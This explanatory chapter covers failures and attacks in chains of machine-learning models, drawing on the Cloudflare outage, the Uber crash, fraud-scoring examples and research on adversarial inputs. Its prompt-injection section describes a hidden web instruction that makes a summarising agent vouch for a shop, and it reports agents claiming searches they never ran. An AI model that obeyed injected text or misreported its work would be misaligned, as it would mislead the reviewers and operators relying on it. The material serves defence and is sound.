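Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out harmful traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and a low score means the request probably came from a bot. Customers can write rules that block low-scoring requests. Because bot operators change their methods quickly, Cloudflare regenerates the file that supplies the model's features every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

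*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to let database users see the descriptions of underlying tables they could already read. The query that built the feature file listed the columns of a named table without specifying a database. On the updated parts of the database, it now returned the underlying tables' columns as well as the original set, so the file contained duplicate features.

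The proxy, the software that handles each request, reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. The permissions change more than doubled the number of rows the query returned, and the bad file contained over 200 features, compared with the about 120 that would result from duplicating each feature once.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new proxy, the code that loaded the file could not handle errors, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. On the payment company's scale, where zero means no sign of abuse, the same fault would have let everyone through.

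The crash became a cascading failure, in which one component's failure causes the components that depend on it to fail. It disrupted a storage service, a login service and Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page used Turnstile. Email still arrived, but the spam filter temporarily lost a source of information about senders' addresses and became less accurate.

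No attacker was involved, although staff at first suspected one. The query ran every five minutes, sometimes on a part of the database that had been updated and sometimes on one that hadn't, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time. A series of very large denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, had also occurred recently.

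An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers first investigated the storage service, where the symptoms had appeared. By 13:37 they were working on restoring an earlier feature file. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place across the network by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from outside, saw error responses without the bot-check components that the proxy normally adds, which fits Cloudflare's explanation.

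An attacker able to write that file could have caused the same outage whenever they chose. A file of normal size with altered features might have done damage that was harder to notice, by making the model miss certain bots or block certain visitors while every machine stayed up. The 200-feature limit would not have detected this tampering, and Cloudflare's distribution system would have spread the file worldwide.

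### How an Uber test vehicle lost a pedestrian's tracking history

Feature data can also be lost in a chain of models when an upstream model changes its output. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor and describes in detail how the software failed.

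The vehicle's perception system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the predicted class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions when predicting the object's path and began again.

| Seconds before impact | Predicted class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
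| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Still after each change, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the vehicle's path |
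| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane and fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before it. The prediction "standing still" worked much like a silent default, because it was valid and the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Uber later changed the system so that it keeps an object's history when the object's class changes, but keeping the history might not have been enough in this case. Even when the class stayed the same, the system predicted that the woman crossing the road would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. After identifying the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced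 to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real figure could be lower. Still, a second system with its own sensors and method of identifying pedestrians would not have failed merely because Uber's classifier kept reclassifying her.

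### Checking features before a model uses them

One of Cloudflare's first planned remedies was to treat configuration files from its own systems like user input, which a program must handle safely even when it is too long, incomplete or malformed. Cloudflare's proxy was written as if internal files would always be valid.

At the payment company, the live service could check each new file of device scores before loading it:

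- A schema check confirms that the file has the right columns and that each value has the right type.
- A range check confirms that every score lies between 0 and 1.
- Count checks confirm that no device appears twice, that few scores are missing and that the number of rows is close to yesterday's.
- An age check confirms that the scores are no more than two hours old.

Verma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 rules that LinkedIn's data owners had written and found that 52% were simple checks on row counts, missing values or ranges. LinkedIn's storage format already records these figures whenever a job writes data, so monitoring does not need to read the data again. This let LinkedIn extend its checks from about 3,000 tables to more than 200,000. Half of the quality signals now arrive within five minutes, whereas scheduled scans took between two and 24 hours.

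An alert still leaves bad data in place until someone responds. Verma and colleagues therefore propose that the storage system reject a bad write, such as one with 5% or more of user identifiers missing, before any reader can see it.

Range checks do not catch values that are wrong but plausible. An account age of 36 passes whether the unit is days or months. If the unit switched from days to months, a comparison with earlier data would show the typical age falling about thirtyfold, but such comparisons can produce many false alarms. Meta's engineers once received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%, but they silenced the alerts because so many were false. Among tens of thousands of features, some are broken at almost any time, and most of those hardly affect the model.

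Shankar and colleagues developed GATE to reduce this noise before retraining. It groups features that tend to change together, compares each day with several earlier ones and raises an alert when a whole group looks abnormal. On data from Instagram, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as likely to point to real problems as those of an earlier method. In one incident, engineers had searched for days among more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one unusual statistic. The most abnormal group consisted largely of audio features, which led them to a sound bug. GATE would be much less useful against an attacker who changes the score of a single phone, because one value barely affects a day's statistics.

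A check can also fail without anyone noticing. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated release check that approved software for two weeks although some of its tests had not run. In one group, neither of the two tests had run, and in another, only six of eight had. The program blocked a release only when a test reported a violation, so a test that never ran could not block one. Jeon added a third result, "unable to determine", which also blocks the release.

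Cloudflare's proxy had a limit on the number of features, and the limit detected the bad file, but the proxy had no safe way to respond. Engineers have to decide in advance how widely a new file may spread before it is known to work, and what the service should do when it rejects one.

### Releasing data in stages

Before the outage, Cloudflare released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers. But configuration changes, including the bot file, reached the whole network almost at once. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, another such change made 28% of the applications behind the network unavailable for about 25 minutes.

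In *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete*, Cloudflare (2026) reports that by May 2026 it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new internal system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and data files, releases them gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses releases that cause trouble. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. For instance, a new version of the software that runs customers' own programs goes first to customers on the free plan. Cloudflare started that release process more than 50 times in one week, so staged releases can still be frequent.

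The company also wrote mandatory engineering rules. One rule requires a service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state. AI tools review all code against these rules and flag violations for a person to examine. Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure.

Staged release works best when harm shows quickly. If the payment company used new device scores for 1% of payments, it would soon notice a crash or a sudden fall in approvals. A file that let more fraud through would seem fine at first, because chargebacks take weeks to arrive. Hourly retraining also limits how long each stage can last. The device team could give each file perhaps ten minutes at 1% and ten more at 10%, but not a whole day.

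### Failing stale, open or closed

When a service rejects new data, it can fail stale and keep using the last good version, fail open and let traffic through unchecked, or fail closed and block it. Cloudflare now fails stale where possible. If its proxies cannot read a new bot file, they keep the old one. If there is no old file, they fail open, because Cloudflare would rather let some bots through than make a website unreachable. For a login service, failing closed is usually safer. During the November outage, people who could not log in through Cloudflare's login service saw an error page, and none reached the protected application unchecked.

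The payment company must make this choice when a device score is missing. The table compares the options for the €400 camera payment from the first section and the thief's payment above. The thief's phone had a score of 0.05 yesterday because it had shown no suspicious activity until then. The honest customer's phone score has not changed. Under fail open, the company treats the phone as harmless and the model scores the rest of the payment as usual.

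| Response to a missing score | Honest customer, true device score 0.35 | Thief, true device score 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, the score arrives | Risk 0.62, review | Risk 0.92, block |
| Fail stale, use yesterday's score | Risk 0.62, review | Risk 0.36, approve |
| Fail open, use a score of 0 | Risk 0.29, approve | Risk 0.32, approve |
| Fail closed | Block | Block |
| Send to a reviewer | Review | Review |

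A service that fails stale keeps using old scores when updates stop. This works well in a short accidental outage, since most phones are as trustworthy as they were an hour ago. Thieves could exploit it by using phones with clean records while the scores are not updating. An age limit on old scores reduces this risk, but a limit that is too strict creates a different risk.

Rajula tested a policy that replaces any value older than its limit with the last value that had met the limit. The location feature described in the first section receives its events 15 seconds late, so a limit of 14 seconds would reject every reading and the replacement would never be refreshed. In a simulation with five features, the share of wrong decisions jumped from 0.4% to 92% when the limits became too strict for all five. The same thing happened with unchanged limits when recalculations arrived faster than the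 system could process them. Waiting for fresh values kept errors to 2.4% or less but delayed requests by up to several seconds. On a small pipeline built from real database and streaming software, the error rate was 35% with limits below the predicted threshold and zero with limits comfortably above it. The data were artificial and the decision rule was simple, so these percentages will not carry over to a fraud system, but an attacker who can flood the device team's pipeline with events may still be able to push every customer onto old scores.

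**Fail open** is often cheap in an accident and expensive in an attack. Suppose that approving a fraudulent €400 payment costs the shop €400, while blocking an honest one costs it €40 in lost profit. If $q$ is the share of fraud among the affected payments, approving them is cheaper than blocking them as long as

$$400q < 40(1-q), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

Ordinary fraud rates are far below one in eleven. But a thief may be able to cause a missing score by using a phone that does not provide a usable identifier. Once thieves learn that payments without a score get through, the share of fraud among those payments will rise, and a policy based on last month's average will be wrong.

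**Failing closed** stops the thief, but it also lets anyone who can interrupt the device service stop every sale. And because the payment company labels blocked payments "fraud", an hour of blocking would add thousands of honest customers to the next training set as fraudsters.

Sending all affected payments to human reviewers prevents the system from automatically approving fraud or blocking legitimate payments, but only until the review queue is full. An attacker could fill the queue with cheap payment attempts and wait for the company to relax its rules.

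The company can do better by distinguishing a single missing score from a general outage. If other phones' scores are arriving normally, the customer may have caused the gap, and the payment should go to a reviewer. If the whole service has failed, the company can use stored scores for up to two hours, then approve small payments up to a limit on their total value and review large ones. It should log the score as missing instead of recording the substitute as a real value, and keep payments it blocked only because of the missing score out of the training data. If a model has already trained on them, the company may need to roll it back.

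## How crafted inputs mislead or overload a chain of models

A customer of the payment company cannot access its feature store or model registry, but can choose the phone, amount, order text and time of a purchase. A thief can use these choices to craft an adversarial input, which is an input altered on purpose to make a model err or do excessive work. In a chain, an attacker often alters the input to one model in order to affect another. For example, the thief makes a phone look harmless to the device-reputation model so that the payment-risk model will accept a stolen card.

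### How an upstream error becomes a downstream decision

A model's sensitivity is the most that its output can change for each unit of change in its input. Let $a = d(x)$ be the device score, $K_d$ the sensitivity of the device-reputation model and $K_p$ the sensitivity of the payment-risk model to the device score. For an original input $x$ and an altered input $x'$, with $a' = d(x')$,

$$|a' - a| \le K_d \, \|x' - x\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |p(a') - p(a)| \le K_p \, |a' - a|.$$

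Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

$$|p(a') - p(a)| \le K_p K_d \, \|x' - x\|.$$

The final output therefore shifts by at most the product of the two sensitivities times the change in the input. In a longer chain, the sensitivities of all the models multiply. Three models with a sensitivity of 2 can enlarge a change up to eightfold, while three with a sensitivity of ½ shrink it to an eighth or less. If the altered data also reaches the last model by another route, the total shift is at most the sum of the bounds for the two routes.

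Suppose, for simplicity, that the payment-risk model reads only the device score $a$ and computes the log-odds of fraud as $5a - 4$. A phone with a score of 0.8 gives log-odds of 0, or a risk of 50%, and the payment goes to a reviewer. If the thief lowers the score to 0.5, the log-odds fall to −1.5 and the risk to $1/(1+e^{1.5})$, about 18%, so the company approves the payment without review.

To compare this with the bound, suppose the device score depends on how many accounts have used the phone in the past month, and one account fewer lowers it by at most 0.1. Then $K_d = 0.1$. The slope of the risk estimate is $5p(1-p)$, which is largest at a risk of 50%, so $K_p = 1.25$. A thief whose phone shows three fewer accounts can lower the risk estimate by at most $1.25 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.375$. The actual fall was 0.32. The same 0.3 change in the device score has much less effect where the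 curve is flat. For example, lowering the score from 0.3 to 0 reduces the risk estimate only from 7.6% to 1.8%.

The bound applies only to scores, because an arbitrarily small change in a score can flip a decision at the threshold. If a payment's risk is exactly 0.5, a drop of 0.01 in the device score is enough to turn a review into an approval. The company can use the bound for payments that are not close to the threshold. Having one fewer account can lower the risk by at most 0.125, so a payment with a risk of 0.63 will still go to a reviewer.

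For large neural networks, the guaranteed sensitivity is usually far greater than any change seen in practice, so engineers have to measure how models respond. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, did this for teams of language-model agents, which are language models that carry out parts of a task and send each other messages. The researchers ran each task with and without an injected error, and another model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. From about 100 such comparisons per agent, they fitted a matrix $M_v$ that converts a change in agent $v$'s input into a change in its output, and a matrix $A_v$ that describes how changes in earlier messages enter that input. For a simple chain of $n$ agents and an initial change $z$, the predicted change at the end is

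$$\hat{y} = M_n A_n \cdots M_2 A_2 \, M_1 A_1 \, z.$$

Where agents are connected by several paths, the contributions of the paths add up.

This method ranked situations by how strongly the final output reacted, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A model fitted directly from the first input to the final output reached 0.47. The method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the reaction, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct model.

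An error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The errors weren't chosen to do the most harm, so a real attack could lower accuracy further.

### When the next model absorbs an error and when it enlarges it

Self-driving vehicles offer the best evidence because they pass data through a long chain. An object detector finds cars and people in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections into paths, another model predicts where each object will go, and a planner chooses what the vehicle does. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and concluded that fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle as a whole.

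*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes commonly recommended settings under which a tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds of video. If an attack had an independent 98% chance of hiding a car from the detector in each frame, it would hide the car for 60 frames in a row only about 30% of the time. The best road test the paper cites succeeded in 72% of frames, which makes a run of 60 practically impossible.

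An attacker can exploit the error correction in an object tracker. For a few frames, an altered patch on a car makes the detector report the car slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treats the shift as movement and assigns the car a false velocity. By the time the detector works normally again, the tracked path has moved too far away to match the real car. The false path can last two seconds, and the real car goes untracked for 0.2 seconds. In a test on 20 recorded video clips, this attack succeeded nearly every time with three altered frames, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. The test assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of both the detector and the tracker.

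Prediction can enlarge an error in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues discuss attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. An attacker can send false signals that make a nonexistent vehicle appear, but current sensors make it difficult to place one within five metres, where it would cause immediate braking. A moving false vehicle farther away is easier to produce. If it persists over many frames, the tracker gives it a path, the prediction model extends that path into the real car's lane, and the planner makes the car brake hard. Combining lidar with a camera stops the error unless the false signal dominates the combination. Pairs of experts worked out these routes by hand, so the analysis shows that the attacks are plausible but not how often they would succeed.

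Two studies from 2023 tested larger parts of the chain. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks on object detection in a closed loop, where each driving decision affects what the sensors detect next. None of the attacks had a system-level effect, such as a collision or a traffic violation. Attacks redesigned to account for the rest of the system did significantly better.

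In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), researchers tuned a driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical perception errors per scenario. They could still construct perception errors that defeated its planner in a variety of scenarios. The attacker in this study could choose the perception errors directly, which is more power than an attacker who controls only a camera image has. Still, the result shows that random tests can reveal little about how a system will perform against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

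A downstream stage tends to absorb an error if it requires evidence over time, combines sources that an attacker can't alter together, or limits how much one value can count. It tends to amplify an error if it extrapolates, if the input is near a threshold, or if it turns one input into many new tasks. At the payment company, averaging a phone's score over a week would reduce the effect of a single false reading, but it would also delay the reaction when a thief takes over a trusted phone.

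Errors can also circulate when models read each other's output. For groups of language-model agents, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives an approximate condition under which an error spreads in its early stage:

$$\beta \, \rho(A) > \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how readily an agent adopts an error from another, $\delta$ how readily it corrects one, and $\rho(A)$ how strongly the network of connections feeds back into itself. If each of five agents reads the other four, $\rho(A) = 4$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the left side is 0.4 and the error spreads. If the same agents form a ring, each reading only one other, $\rho(A) = 1$ and the error dies out. In a one-way chain $\rho(A)$ is zero, so an error cannot keep growing this way, although it may still reach the end of the chain.

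### Features that a customer controls

In a guide for engineers published by the digital bank Nubank, Felipe Almeida says a model is vulnerable to misleading inputs when users can influence its features and gain something by doing so. Credit and card-fraud models meet both conditions. Models that decide immediately are especially exposed, because an attacker can learn from each answer and the attack may go unnoticed for some time.

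A team first has to find out which features matter most, which of them users can change, and in which direction a change moves the score. The importance of a feature is usually easy to calculate. Whether a user can change it depends on where the data comes from, and finding out may require help from the engineers who built the pipeline. At the payment company, the answers might look like this:

| Feature | How a thief might influence it | Possible control |
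|---|---|---|
| Payments on the card in the last ten minutes | Wait between payments | Also count payments over a day and a week |
| Device score | Use a phone with a clean record | Treat a phone that is new to the account as unknown, not as harmless |
| Account age | Take over an old account | Also use the time since the last password change |
| Embedding of the order text | Reword the order, where the shop allows free text | Limit how far the embedding alone can lower the risk |

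The order text is a particular problem because a thief with a licensed copy of the vendor's encoder could search for wording whose embedding resembles that of a harmless order without sending the company any requests, and then try it once. This works even if the encoder has no hidden flaw. An encoder that someone has tampered with is a separate danger.

Almeida lists several ways to make a model less responsive to such features. A team can drop a feature, use a coarser version, replace a customer's own statement with older data from a trusted source, or restrict values to a fixed range. It can also add random noise to the feature in training so the model learns to rely on it less. All of these make the model somewhat less accurate on honest customers, and the guide contains no measurements of that loss or of how much fraud they prevent.

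A company can also make it harder for an attacker to learn from its decisions. If it declines a certain kind of purchase above some amount between €1 and €1,000, an attacker can find the limit to the nearest euro with ten attempts, since each answer can halve the remaining range. Limiting each card to one attempt a day means this takes ten days or ten cards. Almeida also suggests delaying answers, which is possible for a mortgage application but not for a purchase at a checkout.

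To detect attacks, Almeida recommends alerts on decisions instead of on features or raw scores, such as an alert when the share of declined card purchases over six hours falls more than 20% below its level a week earlier. This suits a chain of models because it can reveal an attack through any upstream feature, including one whose importance nobody had recognised. The team can then apply stricter thresholds within minutes using a feature flag, a switch that changes a program's behaviour without a new release. Almeida regards frequent retraining as the only lasting remedy at scale, since each new model can learn from the latest exploits. However, retraining also lets attackers influence what the next model learns.

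These controls protect only the model a team applies them to. If the payments team limits the device score's effect in its own model, other models that read the score remain exposed. A limit in the device-reputation model, such as letting a score fall by no more than 0.1 a day, protects every model that reads the score. In the example above, the thief would need three days to lower the score from 0.8 to 0.5, though a payment right at the review threshold would avoid review on the first day.

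### Injected text that passes from agent to agent

An attacker can target a chain of language models by writing instructions into the data, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text, so it may follow a command in a document as though its operator had written it. If the payment company had an agent summarise a shop's website for the reviewers, a fraudulent shop could hide text on its pages telling the agent to call the shop trustworthy, and the reviewers would see only the summary.

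In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (August 2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues studied how far such content travels. They first examined 147 records of agents at work, in which people had labelled 836 errors. No attacker was involved, but 452 of the errors showed weaknesses that an attacker could use, such as an agent claiming to have found information it had never searched for. All 147 records had received a perfect score for security.

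The team then built a chain of ten agents. An orchestrator hands out the work and a planner divides it into steps. An analyst, a coder and two researchers carry out the steps, a reviewer and a critic check the results, and a summariser and a validator produce the final answer. The team ran this chain with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, totalling 1,080 attack runs. Without an attack, the chain solved 80% of its tasks.

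| Attack | What the attacker must control | Success rate across models | Steps travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | One page or document that an agent reads | 0.61–0.72 | 4–6 |
| False result or approval | The response of one agent | 0.79–0.83 | 4–6 |
| False signal that the work is done | A message through the planner | 0.81–0.86 | Under 2 |
| Substituted agent | A process that answers in an agent's place | 0.76–0.78 | Not stated |

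An attacker who controls only live input can use only the attack through retrieved content. Bappy and colleagues call this attack the most effective, and it caused the sharpest drop in accuracy, but it had the lowest success rate. The false completion signal does not spread far because it ends the task early, before most agents have taken part.

Once an attack had succeeded, the chain rarely recovered. The recovery rate never exceeded 0.22, and it stayed below 0.10 for every model when the attack came through retrieved content or a false completion signal. The reviewer, critic and validator evidently added little protection. One likely reason is that they read what earlier agents had written and did not check independent evidence.

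Bappy and colleagues conclude that the structure of the chain matters more than the choice of model. They report that attack success rates differed by at most 0.07 between models and by 0.25 between types of attack. But their table shows a gap of 0.11 between the best and worst models for retrieved content, so the type of attack mattered roughly twice as much as the model, not four times. Each attack also had its own definition of success, which may explain some of the difference between attacks. For example, injected content had to pass through at least two steps without an agent flagging it, while a false completion signal had to make the agents skip more than half of the plan.

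The paper also gives a formula for the probability of success, and the model is not a variable in it. The probability can still depend on the model, because the formula averages over the messages that agents send, and the model writes those messages.

They propose checks where messages pass between agents. Software would keep retrieved text separate from instructions, compare the steps agents took with the plan, require several agents to agree on a result, and verify each agent's identity cryptographically. They did not test these defences. For the payment company, separating text from instructions matters most. Instead of passing on free text, the website agent could fill in a fixed form with fields such as the shop's age and what it sells. If the fields accept only numbers or choices from a list, the form could not pass on an instruction, though it could still contain a lie from the website.

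### Overloading a chain through its most expensive path

An attacker may also want a system to waste its computing power. In a chain, the cost of an input depends on which models it reaches and how much work each of them receives. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, express this as a sum along the activated path. If $\pi(x)$ is the set of models that input $x$ activates, $c_v$ the cost of one item at model $v$ and $n_v(x)$ the number of items that reach $v$, then in slightly simplified notation

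$$C(x) = \sum_{v \in \pi(x)} c_v \, n_v(x).$$

In an example from May 2026, a traffic camera's detector finds objects in each image and sends every person to a face-recognition model and every car to a licence-plate reader. Face recognition takes 10.4 GFLOPs per object and plate reading takes 332, where one GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. If an altered image makes the detector report 80 people who are not there, the extra work is $80 \times 10.4 = 832$ GFLOPs. If it reports 80 cars instead, the extra work is $80 \times 332 = 26{,}560$ GFLOPs. The attacker has fooled the detector equally well in both cases, but the false cars add about 32 times as much computation.

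The AESOP attack first estimates which path through the chain of models is the one where an attacker can cause the most computation, then alters the image to send work down that path. It changes each pixel by at most 4%. Earlier attacks tried to maximize the detector's work and ignored what happened afterwards. One of them reduced the total work in two of the five systems tested, apparently because the extra detections never reached the models that need the most computation.

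AESOP had its largest effect on a system for monitoring expressways, where it increased the number of operations 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold for the best earlier attack. Processing one image took 5.8 seconds instead of 0.022. The attacker in this case had complete access to the models, including their weights. The largest increase was 58-fold when the attacker knew how the models were connected and could observe each one's inputs, outputs and timing, but had to develop the altered images on a different detector. A member of the public who sees only the final result knows less than either of these attackers.

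The five baseline systems used untrained weights. This has little effect on the work needed to run a model once, which depends mainly on the model's design. It has more effect on the number and type of objects that a detector reports, which determine the path. The paper's figures for the traffic camera are also inconsistent. In one place, attacking the car path multiplies the work by 1,254 and attacking the person path multiplies it by 41; in another, the figures are 983 and 336. The car path multiplier is larger in both cases, but it is about 31 times the person path multiplier in the first and only three times in the second.

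Li and colleagues also built a version of the traffic system with fully trained models and tested several defences on it. In the attacked runs reported below, every image was altered.

| Condition | Inputs per second | Plate readings carried out | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0% |
| Attack, stricter detection threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0% |
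| Attack, stricter threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0% |
| Attack, batching and short queues | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |
| Attack, all three defences | 0.396 | 199 | 96.4% |

The stricter threshold accepts only higher-confidence detections, but many of the false ones passed it. Batching saves time by processing several items at once, but it does not reduce the work. Short queues restored much of the speed by discarding whatever did not fit. However, they discard real cars as well as false ones, so a camera under attack would miss most of the real traffic while appearing to run almost normally.

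An attacker who controls only a few of the images does far less damage. With one altered image in a hundred, the undefended system processed 0.319 images a second, about half its normal rate of 0.662. Batching and the stricter threshold raised this to 0.686 without dropping anything, although the system still performed 806 plate readings instead of 64. A filter trained to recognise altered images caught the bad one in three runs out of five. The severe results in the table therefore apply when an attacker controls a camera's entire view or sends most of a service's requests.

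Delay alone can be a poor sign of an attack. In a smart-home system that ends with a large language model, AESOP increased the number of operations 870-fold but only doubled the response time, because the language model already accounted for most of the delay. The company would see the attack in its computing bill before customers noticed slower responses.

Li and colleagues suggest three better defences, none of which they tested: a budget for each path, alerts when an unusual share of work takes a compute-heavy path, and rules that admit only sufficiently trusted inputs to the most compute-heavy models. A budget set separately for each image or sender can at least confine the damage. With a limit of 20 plate readings per image, the 80 false cars would use at most 6,640 GFLOPs instead of 26,560. Real cars in that image might still go unread, but false cars in somebody else's image could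 not displace them, as they can in a shared queue.

The most expensive path at the payment company is human review. If a review costs €3, a thousand payments with risk scores just above 0.5 cost the company €3,000, while the same number of clearly harmless or clearly fraudulent payments cost almost nothing. Limiting reviews per card, phone and shop would contain this expense, provided that the company does not automatically approve payments above the limit.

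### Misleading a model cascade

A model cascade must decide which questions to pass from a cheap model to a stronger one. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades in which a small language model makes this decision. It reads the question and the cheap model's answer, then either accepts the answer or passes the question on. An attacker can therefore try to make the cheap model answer wrongly, make the decision model accept the wrong answer, or make it pass on questions the cheap model has already answered correctly.

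Their May 2026 study covered 33 cascades with two or three stages. The attack adds a short, meaningless string to the end of a question. One half of the string targets the cheap model's answer, and the other targets the decision model. The search for the second half favors strings that keep the answer wrong, because words that influence the decision could otherwise correct the answer by accident.

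Accuracy fell by up to 84.6% and token cost, which weights the amount of text by the size of the model that processes it, rose by up to 148.9%. These are relative changes from different versions of the attack, and a single attack does not achieve both. Results for one cascade that classifies news headlines show the trade-off:

| Attack | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.43 |
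| Let the cascade stop at wrong answers | 23% | 7.26 |
| Pass on 40% of the wrong answers | 43.5% | 15.99 |
| Pass on all of them | 63% | 22.45 |

The attack that reduces accuracy the most also makes the cascade cheaper to run, because fewer questions reach the strong model. An operator who monitors only costs might mistake this for an improvement.

In these tests the attacker had full access to the cheap model and the decision model. Sun and colleagues also tried strings developed on one cascade, unchanged, on others. On three two-stage cascades of commercial models, accuracy fell by 17 to 21%, in one case from 94% to 74.5%. Cost also fell, by 15 to 45%, although the paper's text describes it as increasing. The largest effects were on cascades of openly available models, and many of those cascades began with a very weak model. The cheap model in the headline example was GPT-2, which was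 right only 48% of the time even without an attack. The results on commercial models are probably a better guide to what an outsider could do to a deployed service.

A cascade can make more errors than its strongest model would make alone. Let $s$ be the share of questions that stop at the cheap model, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of the cheap and the strong model on those particular questions. For a cascade with two stages, the result that Sun and colleagues derive reduces to

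$$\text{cascade's error rate} - \text{strong model's error rate} = s \, (e_1 - e_2).$$

Suppose 60% of questions normally stop early, and the cheap model gets 5% of these wrong, while the strong model would get 4% wrong. The cascade then makes 0.6 percentage points more errors than the strong model alone. If an attack raises the share of questions that stop early to 90%, and the error rates on them to 40% for the cheap model and 15% for the strong one, the difference grows to 22.5 percentage points.

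The difference can also be negative, because the cheap model may be right on some questions that the strong one gets wrong. The paper describes this as untypical, but one of its cascades reached 78% accuracy before the attack, compared with 76% for the strong model alone. Under attack, the cascade's accuracy fell to 21% and the strong model's to 63%.

Filters that look for strange text offered partial protection. One compares the number of characters with the number of tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. At its strictest setting, it stopped roughly 80% of attacks on the headline cascade but also interfered with 45.5% of ordinary inputs. Another filter, based on unusual characters, stopped about a quarter of the attacks at its strictest setting and interfered with only 6.5% of ordinary inputs. Adding random noise to the attack string barely helped, raising accuracy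 under the most damaging attack from 23% to 29%.

Sun and colleagues advise operators to avoid very small or poorly calibrated decision models and to watch for unusual changes in how many questions each stage passes on. Alerts should cover falls as well as rises, since a sudden fall can mean that an early stage is accepting wrong answers. Routers, which choose a model before any model has answered, have the same weakness. So do the payment company's thresholds, because a thief who lowers the risk score avoids both the block and the reviewer who might have noticed the fraud.

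### Adding independent checks

A common response to all these attacks is to add another model that checks the others. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates how much this can help when each of several agents does part of a task and one surviving error spoils the result. If $n$ agents each err with probability $p$ and the checker catches a share $q$ of the errors, the assumptions give a failure rate of

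$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-q)\bigr)^n.$$

With five agents that each err 5% of the time, the task fails 23% of the time without a checker. A checker that catches 80% of errors reduces this to 5%.

As evidence, the paper cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines such a factor as the share of tasks that a group of agents fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. By that definition, a factor of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails fewer than 6% of tasks, so the figure cannot apply to agents in general.

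The calculation also assumes that the agents make errors independently, but an attacker will try to make them fail together. A false web page that all five agents read can mislead all of them, as well as the checker if it reads the same page. This may be why Yu and colleagues found that errors in a shared input did so much more damage than errors in one agent's input. A checker is therefore most useful when it has evidence that the attacker cannot alter at the same time. The payment company could get such evidence by sending a confirmation request to the cardholder's own bank, but not by adding a second fraud model that reads the same device score.

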